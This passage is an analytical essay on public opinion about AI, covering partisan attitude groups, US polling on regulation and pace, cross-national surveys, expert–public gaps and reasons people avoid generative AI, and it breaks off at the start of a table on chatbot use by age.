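Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tried to map such beliefs in a study for the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar combinations of answers. For example, if people who expect lower prices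 usually also expect AI to help workers, while people who expect worse products usually expect layoffs, the method would put them in separate groups without using their age, income or party.

The analysis produced four groups. People in one group are highly supportive of AI because they expect it to assist workers and expect companies to pass on the gains as lower prices and better products. People in another group see AI as a threat and expect companies to use it to replace skilled workers and save money, at consumers' expense.

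The supportive group also wants the government to act, and tends to favour help with adapting, such as retraining or financial support for people who change industries. Those who feel threatened prefer measures that delay or stop job losses, which might include heavy regulation or bans on some systems. Both groups could answer yes if a survey asked only whether the government should protect workers from AI.

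The researchers found that these beliefs line up with existing political preferences, and they warn that politicians could exploit the division. That seems plausible, but a single survey can't show whether people's beliefs about AI come from their party or both come from something else, such as their view of business. It also can't show that the groups will last. The study's main contribution is to link what people expect AI to do to the economy with the policies they support, because people who now give pollsters the same answer could divide along those lines.

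### Where Americans expect benefits

In the YouGov poll in which 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, many Americans also said they expect big benefits from it. Some people see both benefits and risks. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican in Virginia, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centres help the country compete, but he worried about how much electricity they use.

People are most positive about what chatbots do for them now. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and one in twenty said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel more productive. About three in ten adults also said chatbots help keep them informed. Views on creativity are closer, as about 20% of adults said chatbots help theirs and 11% said chatbots hurt it. Adults under 30 are almost evenly divided, with 25% reporting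 help and 20% harm.

Medicine has long been a source of optimism about AI. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 24% for education and 23% for jobs. But in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report that 60% are uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care, while 30% are comfortable. Americans are more open to AI that translates for patients or does administrative work, especially if a person checks the results. They are split on whether AI would make patients healthier, and young adults have grown more pessimistic about this since 2022.

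Americans' hopes for AI tend to be about specific tasks, often done under supervision. About three in ten think it could make healthcare easier to get, while about half think it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors. The same patients would probably react very differently to a hospital that introduced an AI translator than to one that let AI decide on insurance claims.

### What people want done

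Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, which offered four options, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Support for safety rules is higher still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who called it very important. But "guardrails" is a vague, appealing word, and the question mentioned no drawback. The question about independent safety standards is more informative because it did. It asked whether companies should have to meet such standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes, while 9% were opposed. That is strong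 evidence that most people would accept some delay in return for safety, though it does not show how long a delay they would accept or who they think should write the standards.

Fear of extinction explains only part of this. Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). The reputation of AI companies may matter as much. Only 3% of Americans have a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, and 45% have none.

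AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

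Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation. They differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. A law that protected truck drivers by banning driverless trucks would force a choice between two of the goals, and the poll doesn't show which one people would give up. Borwein's groups suggest that people who agree on protecting workers could then disagree about how to do it, with some asking for the ban and others for retraining.

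Two-thirds of Americans also have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This distrust doesn't contradict the 86%, since someone can want strict rules and still expect officials to handle them badly. But it could make people less enthusiastic about any particular bill.

### Whether AI decides votes

A candidate can't infer from these majorities how many votes AI will decide. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the highway he knows. AI could plausibly decide the vote of someone in his position. Another person might agree that AI is moving too fast but choose a candidate because of rent or abortion.

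To measure how much AI matters to voters, a pollster would have to list it alongside prices, healthcare, immigration and other issues and ask people which matter most to their vote. AP-NORC's list compared only goals within AI policy, so a voter who said it was "extremely important" for AI policy to protect workers was not ranking AI policy above inflation. Eight in ten want human control, but the share who would switch candidates over it could be far smaller.

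An issue also changes few votes if people see no difference between the parties on it. About five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. Trump's approval rating on AI was 31%, with 67% disapproving. Some of that disapproval probably comes from people who dislike his handling of most things, so it is weak evidence that AI in particular was reducing his support.

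AI may influence votes more when the issue is data centres. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres played a prominent part in major races before the midterms. A voter who trusts neither party on AI can still find out which candidate wants to stop a nearby data centre.

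## Opinion in other countries and among AI experts

In international surveys, Americans are among the people most worried about AI. When Pew Research Center asked its question about AI in daily life in 25 countries in 2025, the United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were more concerned than excited, at 50% each. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that this share was 34% in the median country and only 16% in South Korea. Low concern did not mean excitement, though, as the largest share of people who were mainly excited was 29%, in Israel.

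The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 32% the opposite. The table compares the two surveys. Its last column gives the share of university graduates in the Melbourne sample, which affects how far the results can be trusted.

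| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | No answer (Pew) | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne) | Graduates in Melbourne sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 1% | 35% | 56% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | 0% | 30% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 2% | 37% | 50% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 1% | 37% | 31% |
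| Japan | 28% | 16% | 1% | 41% | 57% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 78% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 26% | 55% | 87% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 1% | 49% | 73% |
| China | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | 69% | 76% |

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey, shows a similar pattern. In the 2026 edition, which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous about products and services that use AI, compared with an average of 50%, and that 29% are excited.

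The 2025 edition illustrates the gap between China and the West. In China, 78% expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with an average of 56%, according to the public opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In the United States, 33% expected AI to make their own job better, compared with an average of 40%.

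These surveys are more consistent on which countries are positive about AI than on whether attitudes are improving. In the Ipsos surveys, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Gillespie and colleagues found a decline across the 17 countries they surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again two years later. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. Attitudes became less favourable in 15 of the 17 countries, including those three.

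The wording may be responsible. Ipsos asks about the "drawbacks" of products and services, while the Melbourne survey asks about "risks". Someone may see few drawbacks in a translation app and still have become more aware of what could go wrong with AI.

### Who is missing from the samples

In the Melbourne survey, 96% of Indian employees used AI at work. Within a few months, Pew's interviewers in India found that only 46% of adults had heard even a little about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and the rest gave no answer.

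The Melbourne and Pew surveys reached very different people. The Melbourne researchers used online panels, and 87% of their Indian respondents had a degree. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Nigeria and eight other countries, and by telephone in most of the richer ones. The Melbourne researchers acknowledge that people who answer online surveys in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Stanford HAI makes the same point about Nigeria. The Ipsos AI Monitor also relies mainly on online panels, so its figures for poorer countries may be skewed in the same way.

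Surveys that leave out people who are seldom online probably make a country look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. The difference between groups can be large. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 52% of Greeks who go online several times a day or less were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. In about half of the 25 countries surveyed, people with less education were also more likely to be concerned.

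Gillespie and colleagues found that age and education did not explain the differences between countries. This suggests that Indian graduates are more positive about AI than British graduates of the same age. But neither this check nor weighting can show the opinions of people who were never on the panel, such as farmers without internet access.

Pew's face-to-face interviews also found a low level of concern in India. Even when people who gave no answer are excluded, about 26% of Indians were mainly concerned, roughly half the American share. India's enthusiasm is less well supported, since only 16% of Indians told Pew that they were mainly excited, close to the 13% in Britain. Nigeria's figure also falls, from 74% in the Melbourne survey to 20% who were mainly excited in Pew's. The questions differ, so sampling can't explain the whole drop, but a supporter of AI who cites the online figures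 as the view of "most Nigerians" goes well beyond the evidence.

Pew did not survey China, so there is no such cross-check for it. Some people there may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that the state promotes. The 69% is fair evidence about educated Chinese internet users but much weaker evidence about the rest of the population.

### Why countries differ

Of the explanations that researchers and pollsters have proposed, trust in institutions has the most support. Pew found that 89% of people in India trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 19% were mainly concerned about AI, while in Greece the figures were 22% and 47%. Across all 25 countries in Pew's data, the correlation between trust and concern was about −0.5 (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 that concern fell in perfect step with rising trust). The link is loose, however. In Australia, 65% trusted their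 country to regulate AI, but people were almost as worried as Americans.

Gillespie and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They built a statistical model of what predicts a person's trust in AI and compared the influence of knowledge of AI, its benefits, worry about its risks, and confidence in institutions and current laws. Confidence in institutions and laws had the strongest influence, followed by benefits.

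Neither result shows whether trust or enthusiasm comes first. People who like AI may be more willing to believe that their government can handle it, and Poushter and colleagues found that enthusiasts tend to trust their country more. Trust is also hard to measure consistently. In 2025, 61% of Argentines told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but only 33% told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate it effectively. The United States came last of 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, with 31%. In Pew's survey, the US figure was 44%, twice that of Greece, which Ipsos did not include.

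Another possible explanation is that people associate new technology with a better life where incomes are rising fast. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* says that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", and people in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more hopeful than Europeans and North Americans about AI's effect on jobs. The Melbourne researchers suggest that AI may help more where services are scarce, for example by giving medical advice where there are few doctors. In their survey, 84% of people in emerging economies had seen AI improve outcomes for people, compared with 64% in advanced ones.

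But these surveys compare attitudes toward AI with what people expect of the economy, and someone who already likes AI will tend to expect it to create jobs. A proper test would compare attitudes with actual income growth. Income level alone does not explain much, since Brazilians are three times as likely as the richer South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI.

Age explains only part of the pattern. Older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of Pew's 25 countries. The gap was among the widest in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Concern should therefore be somewhat lower in countries with many young people, such as India and Nigeria. But 47% of American adults under 30 were mainly concerned that year, a far higher share than among Indian adults overall. Concern was low in Japan and South Korea, despite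 their old populations.

Experience with AI is also an uncertain explanation for the differences between countries. People who use AI more also trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48 in the Melbourne data, and the six countries with the highest use (Nigeria, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, India, China and Saudi Arabia) were also the most trusting. But trust may lead people to use AI as much as use leads them to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed twice, the share of employees whose organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Attitudes should have improved over that period if use by itself made countries more positive.

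The evidence also conflicts on whether people in poorer countries use AI more. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI contrasts the survey's high workplace use in emerging economies with population-wide data showing that adoption rises with a country's income. The online panels probably explain much of this contradiction. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google, over half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year, so use is now common among the people such surveys reach.

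Media coverage is the explanation with the least evidence. Newspapers in one country may focus on layoffs and deepfakes while those in another celebrate domestic AI companies, but none of these surveys links people's attitudes to what their media reported. The closest evidence is that people who have heard more about AI tend to be more excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little, and Pew Research Center found the same tendency in many countries. That counts slightly against the idea that coverage mostly frightens people, but people who are keen on AI also seek out news about it. A researcher could test the media explanation by rating the tone of coverage in each country and checking whether it predicts later changes in opinion.

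### How experts compare with the American public

AI experts in the United States differ from other Americans even more than South Koreans do. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. To find the experts, Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked up email addresses for those who lived in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work or research related to AI (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

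| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
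| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

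Experts and the public differ most on whether AI will benefit them personally and on how it will affect work. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, but they also chose to work on it and earn their living from it. For an engineer at an AI company, the benefits of AI include a salary. A call centre worker who expects no benefit may be judging their own prospects just as accurately.

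Experts are less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce employment overall, but more likely to expect it to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%). About three-quarters of both groups expect fewer jobs for cashiers.

No census of AI experts exists, so Pew could not weight their answers as it does the public's. The results describe only the experts who took part, who may not be typical of the field. The makeup of the sample matters because experts' views differ by gender and employer. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women said AI's impact on the country would be positive. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still about three times the public's figure, so the surplus of men explains only a small part of the gap. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would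 act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Experts and the public have similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Only about one in ten in either group expected AI to be good for elections. Stanford HAI says that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", with elections and personal relationships as the exceptions. That fairly describes their predictions but could mislead readers about their views on policy. Supporters of AI can cite experts to argue that it will do good, but most experts share the public's worry about weak regulation, so supporters can't cite them to dismiss that worry as ill-informed.

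### What experts and the public expect to happen

A newer comparison of AI experts and the public uses forecasts instead of opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks both groups for numerical forecasts of the same developments. Stanford HAI compares the median forecasts, which limits the influence of a few extreme answers.

Across 68 forecasts, experts consistently expected faster progress than the public did. On questions about AI's capabilities, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. For 2040, experts expected 30% of US adults to use an AI companion daily, and the public expected 20%. AI's electricity use was an exception, with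 the public forecasting higher consumption than experts did.

Most of the public's forecasts were lower than the experts', so expecting faster AI progress does not explain why the public was more worried in Pew's results. The two groups must disagree about something else, perhaps about who will gain from AI. The forecasts do not measure approval, since someone could predict that millions of people will have AI companions and still dread that outcome.

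In July 2025, Elon University asked 1,005 US adults whether AI's effects on people would be more positive or more negative. According to Stanford HAI, 48% of adults expected AI's effect on people's decision-making and problem-solving to be more negative than positive by 2035, compared with 30% of experts. For people's ability to think critically about their own thinking, the figures were 53% of adults and 36% of experts. The two groups were about equally worried about mental well-being.

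### Right about the group, wrong about the public

People can be right about opinion in their own group and wrong about opinion elsewhere, even if nobody hides their views. Of the AI experts Pew surveyed, 76% expected AI to benefit them, compared with 24% of American adults, so an engineer who has just come home from an AI conference might overestimate how many people expect to benefit. Similarly, a critic in Ohio might assume that half of all people are mainly worried about AI because half of Americans are, but the share in South Korea is about a third of that.

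## Why some people do not use generative AI

In February 2026, 51% of American adults said they never used an AI chatbot. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports the reasons these non-users gave Pew Research Center. A translator who gave up ChatGPT on principle and a retired plumber who has never had a reason to open it would both answer "never", so the figure doesn't show that a majority has quietly rejected AI, though critics could present it that way.

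Other non-users might like to try the tools but don't know how. Lee (2026) warns in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* that governments and employers will target the wrong people if they don't separate this group from those who see no need. A free class might help someone who doesn't know where to start, but it would do little for the plumber and nothing for the translator.

### Who the non-users are

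Among American adults aged 65 and over, 77% never use chatbots. The share is 58% among those aged 50 to 64, 39% among those aged 30 to 49, and 34% among those under 30. Race makes less difference, except that only 29% of English-speaking Asian adults never use chatbots, compared with 50% to 54% of Hispanic, Black and White adults.

Disapproval of AI is probably not the main reason some people do not use chatbots. Older people use them least, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. The number of non-users is therefore a poor measure of the number of critics, because it includes many older people who have no strong view and leaves out young people who dislike AI but use it anyway.

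Not using generative AI looks more like a decision when everyone around has access to it. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students at this small American college had not used it during the school year. Most must have known about it, since 90% said their professors had put an AI policy on the syllabus. Almost half of the students in humanities and interdisciplinary majors had not used it, compared with about a fifth in natural sciences and mathematics. Chatbots can draft a history essay as easily as a lab report, so a lack of practical use probably doesn't explain that gap. But only 529 students answered, a third of those invited, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

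Growing hostility to AI doesn't necessarily lead more people to avoid it. Weinberg, who heads the search company DuckDuckGo, cites Gallup figures in which the share of Generation Z who were angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% between 2025 and 2026, while the share who never used it fell from 21% to 19%.

Non-users are a clearer majority in the European Union. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. The share ranged from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania. It was 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. National statistical institutes questioned about 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data (2026), and named tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Midjourney as examples.

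The share of people who count as non-users depends heavily on the definition. In Spain, the *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025) by INE, the national statistics institute, found that 37.9% had used generative AI in the previous three months, which leaves 62% who had not. *El uso frecuente de ChatGPT en España sube del 4% al 28%* (2026), by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, reports that only 21% of Spaniards had never used an AI application. INE would count someone who tried ChatGPT once, a year ago, as a non-user, while Funcas would count them as a user. Respondents may also have taken "AI application" to include more than generative AI.

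### The reasons they give

Pew asked non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. INE also offered five answers, including "other reasons", and must have let people choose several, because its percentages add up to 207%. Eurostat reports only the main reason.

| Reason for not using the tools | US, major reason | US, major or minor reason | Spain, any reason | EU, main reason |
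|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest (US) or no need (Spain, EU) | 60% | 83% | 67.1% | 64% |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 54% | 79% | 43.8% | 7% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% | not offered | not offered |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% | 43.4% | 14% |
| Didn't know they existed | not offered | not offered | 24.7% | 9% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 14% | not offered | not offered |

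Lack of need or interest is the most common reason in every column. It is also the most common reason in every eurozone country, according to ING's *AI monthly*, and in South Korea. Lee reports that 55.5% of respondents to an official South Korean survey had not used generative AI, and that 49.5% of those non-users cited a lack of interest or need.

People who have no use for a chatbot may still distrust the company behind it. In the American figures, 83% of non-users gave lack of interest as a reason and 79% gave privacy, so at least 62% must have given both. The survey can't show which of the two reasons keeps these people away.

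The three surveys differ most on privacy, which 79% of American non-users, 44% of Spanish ones and 7% of European ones cited. National attitudes may explain some of the difference, but the format of the question probably matters more. INE counted more than one reason per person, while Eurostat counted only the main one, so its figure leaves out people who worry about privacy but mainly have no need for AI. The 7% is a fair estimate of how many non-users consider privacy the main obstacle, but not of how many worry about it.

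Question format may also affect comparisons between countries. ING notes that Spain has the eurozone's highest shares of people who didn't know the tools existed or didn't know how to use them. If Spain gave Eurostat figures from a question that allowed several answers, the format would explain some of that lead.

Some published European figures are much lower. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives 39% for "no need" and 4% for privacy, and describes these as the answers of people who hadn't used the tools. These appear to be shares of the whole population, including users. EIGE's *Individuals* (2026), the EU gender equality institute's copy of the dataset's guide, lists three possible denominators for each percentage: all individuals, recent internet users, and people who haven't used generative AI.

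The reasons people give vary with education. In INE's 2025 survey, 56% of Spanish non-users who had finished only primary school said they didn't know how to use the tools, and 35% said they didn't know the tools existed. Among non-users with doctorates, the shares were 33% and 13%. Those with doctorates were more likely to say they had no need for the tools (76%, compared with 62%), while concern about privacy was similar in the two groups. Pensioners were more than twice as likely as students to say they didn't know how to use the tools (53% and 23%).

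In Pew's survey, 67% of people who don't use chatbots said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, including 40% who were "not at all" likely to. That 40% is about one in five American adults. It is a rough upper limit on how many non-users firmly refuse to use chatbots, since people who simply have no need for one might well give the same answer.

But such expectations can be wrong. INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026) reports that 54.8% of people in Spain had used generative AI in the previous three months, up 16.9 points in a year, which means the share of non-users fell by more than a quarter. In the United States, chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Many of the new users would presumably have said earlier that they did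 not need it. People who see no need for generative AI can change their minds as soon as a colleague shows them something useful, but objections of principle probably last longer.

### Refusing AI for some tasks

People who use generative AI may still refuse to use it for some tasks. Someone may use ChatGPT to plan a holiday but not to write a wedding speech. Researchers led by Jacob Steffen and Taylor Wells at Brigham Young University in Utah studied such decisions.

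*Resistance to Generative AI* (Wells, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) first surveyed experienced users of generative AI, so the term "non-users" in BYU's news release is misleading. These participants described situations in which they had chosen not to use AI and explained why. The researchers turned the answers into scenarios for a second survey, whose participants rated how likely they would be to use or avoid AI in each scenario and how concerned they were about possible problems. The situations included schoolwork, art, medical and financial advice, eulogies and major life decisions.

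Four concerns stood out:

- **Output quality:** the result may be inaccurate or unreliable.
- **Ethical implications:** using AI may be illegal, dishonest or immoral.
- **Risk:** the tool may be unsafe or may use private data.
- **Human connection:** the exchange may feel artificial and lack the benefits of dealing with a person.

In the first survey, participants gave their own reasons for not using AI, so the researchers were less likely to overlook an important one. The second survey let them check whether people with stronger concerns were also more inclined to avoid AI. In summarizing their findings, Wells and colleagues name output quality, ethics and the loss of human connection as significant predictors of non-use, but not risk. People may worry about their data and still use the tool. However, the participants rated imagined situations, so the study measured what they thought they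 would do.

The study helps explain how someone counted as a user in one poll can say in conversation that they refuse to use generative AI, but it can't explain why 77% of older Americans never use chatbots. Steffen compares generative AI to a hammer, useful for some jobs and counterproductive for others.

### Objections to what the tools do

People who distrust AI's accuracy often complain that they have to check its answers, which can take as long as doing the work themselves. Chatbots make fewer mistakes than they did in 2023, so people who gave up on them then may have an outdated impression. But some of the errors chatbots still make are as fluently written as correct answers, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't easily spot them. Most AI experts also worry about accuracy, so the concern isn't a sign of ignorance.

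People who fear losing a skill may object to AI even when its output is perfect. A student who gives every assignment to AI may finish quickly, Wells told BYU, "but you didn't learn at all". At St. Olaf, 46% of students said AI didn't help them think more critically at all, while 12% said it helped quite a bit or very much. *Fad, Fraud, or Future?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of attitudes to ChatGPT, also describes a tension between independence and overdependence.

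An experiment in Turkey supports part of this worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. The students solved more practice problems than classmates without it, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The danger therefore depends on how people use the tool, and there are ways to avoid it besides refusing AI altogether.

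People who value human contact often care most about the effort another person has made. A widow reading a condolence letter may care less about its style than about the hour a friend spent writing it. Better software would not remove that objection. The size of this group is uncertain. *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) reports on a survey by Future, the publisher of the technology site TechRadar. One headline says that 31% of people are "ditching AI" for human interaction, but another uses the same figure for a fall in heavy daily use, so neither claim is reliable enough to repeat.

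People worry about the privacy of what they type into chatbots, such as symptoms, debts and complaints about a spouse. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used ordinary customers' conversations to train models unless the customers opted out. Customers who know they can opt out can reduce that risk, but they still have to trust the company to store their conversations safely.

### Objections to how companies make and sell them

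Many artists and writers object that AI companies copied their work without asking or paying, and then sold a product that competes with them. A novelist who holds this view may refuse on principle to use a chatbot, even for a shopping list. It is hard to tell how many people avoid generative AI for this reason, because the Pew, INE and Eurostat surveys didn't offer it as an answer.

The factual part of the objection is largely correct, since companies did train models on copyrighted books without permission. It is less clear whether this broke the law. In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A writer can still think that a company was morally obliged to ask, even if the law didn't require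 it.

Some people avoid generative AI for environmental reasons, because they don't want to add to its use of electricity and water. A single short question uses little of either. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. At that rate, a hundred prompts would use about as much energy as boiling a mug of water. The estimate leaves out training the model and the water that power stations use, and generating video takes far more energy than answering a short question.

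Total electricity use is a more serious concern. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. A person who gives up chatbots to shrink their own footprint will save very little, but one who wants to avoid supporting the construction of more data centres has a stronger case. Ipsos (2026) found that 54% of respondents across 32 countries agreed that AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs.

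Fear for jobs can lead people to refuse AI out of solidarity or self-defence. An illustrator may not want to practise with software that clients could use to replace her. Others learn the tools to stay employable. Lee cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of more than a billion job advertisements, in which jobs that required specific AI skills offered 62% more pay on average. A typical refuser probably gives up less than that, because many of those jobs may be for engineers who would earn well anyway. Expecting job losses doesn't usually stop people from using AI. Most Americans under 30 expect them, yet two-thirds of that age group use chatbots.

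Distrust of the companies can strengthen all these objections. A privacy setting reassures only people who believe the company will respect it, and people will not accept an estimate of water use unless they trust its publisher. But this distrust is too common among Americans to explain by itself why some of them do not use generative AI.

### Reasons people volunteer and reasons they tick

*Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) reports on a survey by Inflection AI, an American company, of about 100 US adults who hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. Respondents first explained in their own words whether that week was an exception, they had decided not to use chatbots, or they just hadn't tried one. On a later screen, they ticked every reason that applied from a list of 25.

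When asked to explain in their own words, most non-users said they had no use for a chatbot. "I did not use this last week because I did not need it," one wrote. Barely 7% mentioned the environment. But when they were shown a list of reasons, 62% ticked environmental impact, more than chose any other reason. The next most common choice was the view that AI is overhyped and distracts from human connection, followed by distrust of AI companies and what they do with data. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had volunteered. The sample's margin of error is about 10 points, far too small to account for the 55-point gap between the two figures for the environment.

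People answering an open question give the reasons that come to mind and seem worth typing, so they leave out reasons they hold but don't think of at that moment. A closed question gives them a list of reasons to choose from. The list can remind them of a real concern, but they may also agree with anything that sounds sensible, and reasons that aren't on the list can't be counted. For example, a man asked why he has no dog may say that his flat is small. If he is shown a list, he may also tick vet bills, barking and hair on the sofa. He could be sincere about all of them, though a bigger flat might be enough to change his mind.

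People in Inflection's survey were asked to tick every reason that applied, and they ticked 6.2 on average, so the 62% who ticked the environment can't mean that most of them avoid generative AI because of it. The 7% who mentioned the environment in response to the open question probably understates concern, because that question was about last week's behaviour, which invites a practical answer.

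Kaye goes further and suggests that the environment is "the acceptable language for a deeper distrust" of AI and its makers. The survey only weakly supports this. Distrust of the companies was a separate option on the checklist, and many people ticked it, so they didn't need to express it through another answer. To test this, a researcher could ask people who ticked environmental impact whether they would use a chatbot that ran entirely on clean energy. If most still said no, the environment would probably not be their main reason.

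The non-users in the survey may also be unrepresentative because of how they were recruited. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026) reports a companion survey of 1,000 chatbot users, who were recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific and offered $6.75 for about 15 minutes. Among those who started that survey, 85% had used a chatbot in the past week, whereas only 49% of American adults ever use one. Kaye doesn't say where the non-users came from. If they also came from Prolific, they were at ease online and had still not used a chatbot that week, so the sample probably contained a larger share of deliberate refusers than the non-user population does. However, the sample wasn't made up only of refusers, as about one in ten said they used chatbots now and then.

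Inflection AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *State of Consumer AI Research Report 2026* (2026) predicts that the future will belong to systems with emotional as well as technical intelligence, which the company promotes. Evidence that people distrust the largest AI companies could also help a smaller rival. But Kaye concedes that a newcomer can't rebuild trust by insisting that it is different. He also concedes that many people don't need a chatbot, which is an inconvenient finding for a company that wants to sell one.

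## Why people use tools they would rather restrict

The share of American adults who use chatbots grew from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, and supporters of AI cite such growth as a sign of approval. About half of the users, or 24% of all adults, used chatbots every day, as Gottfried and colleagues report. McClain gives the figures by age:

| Age | Had used a chatbot, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 |
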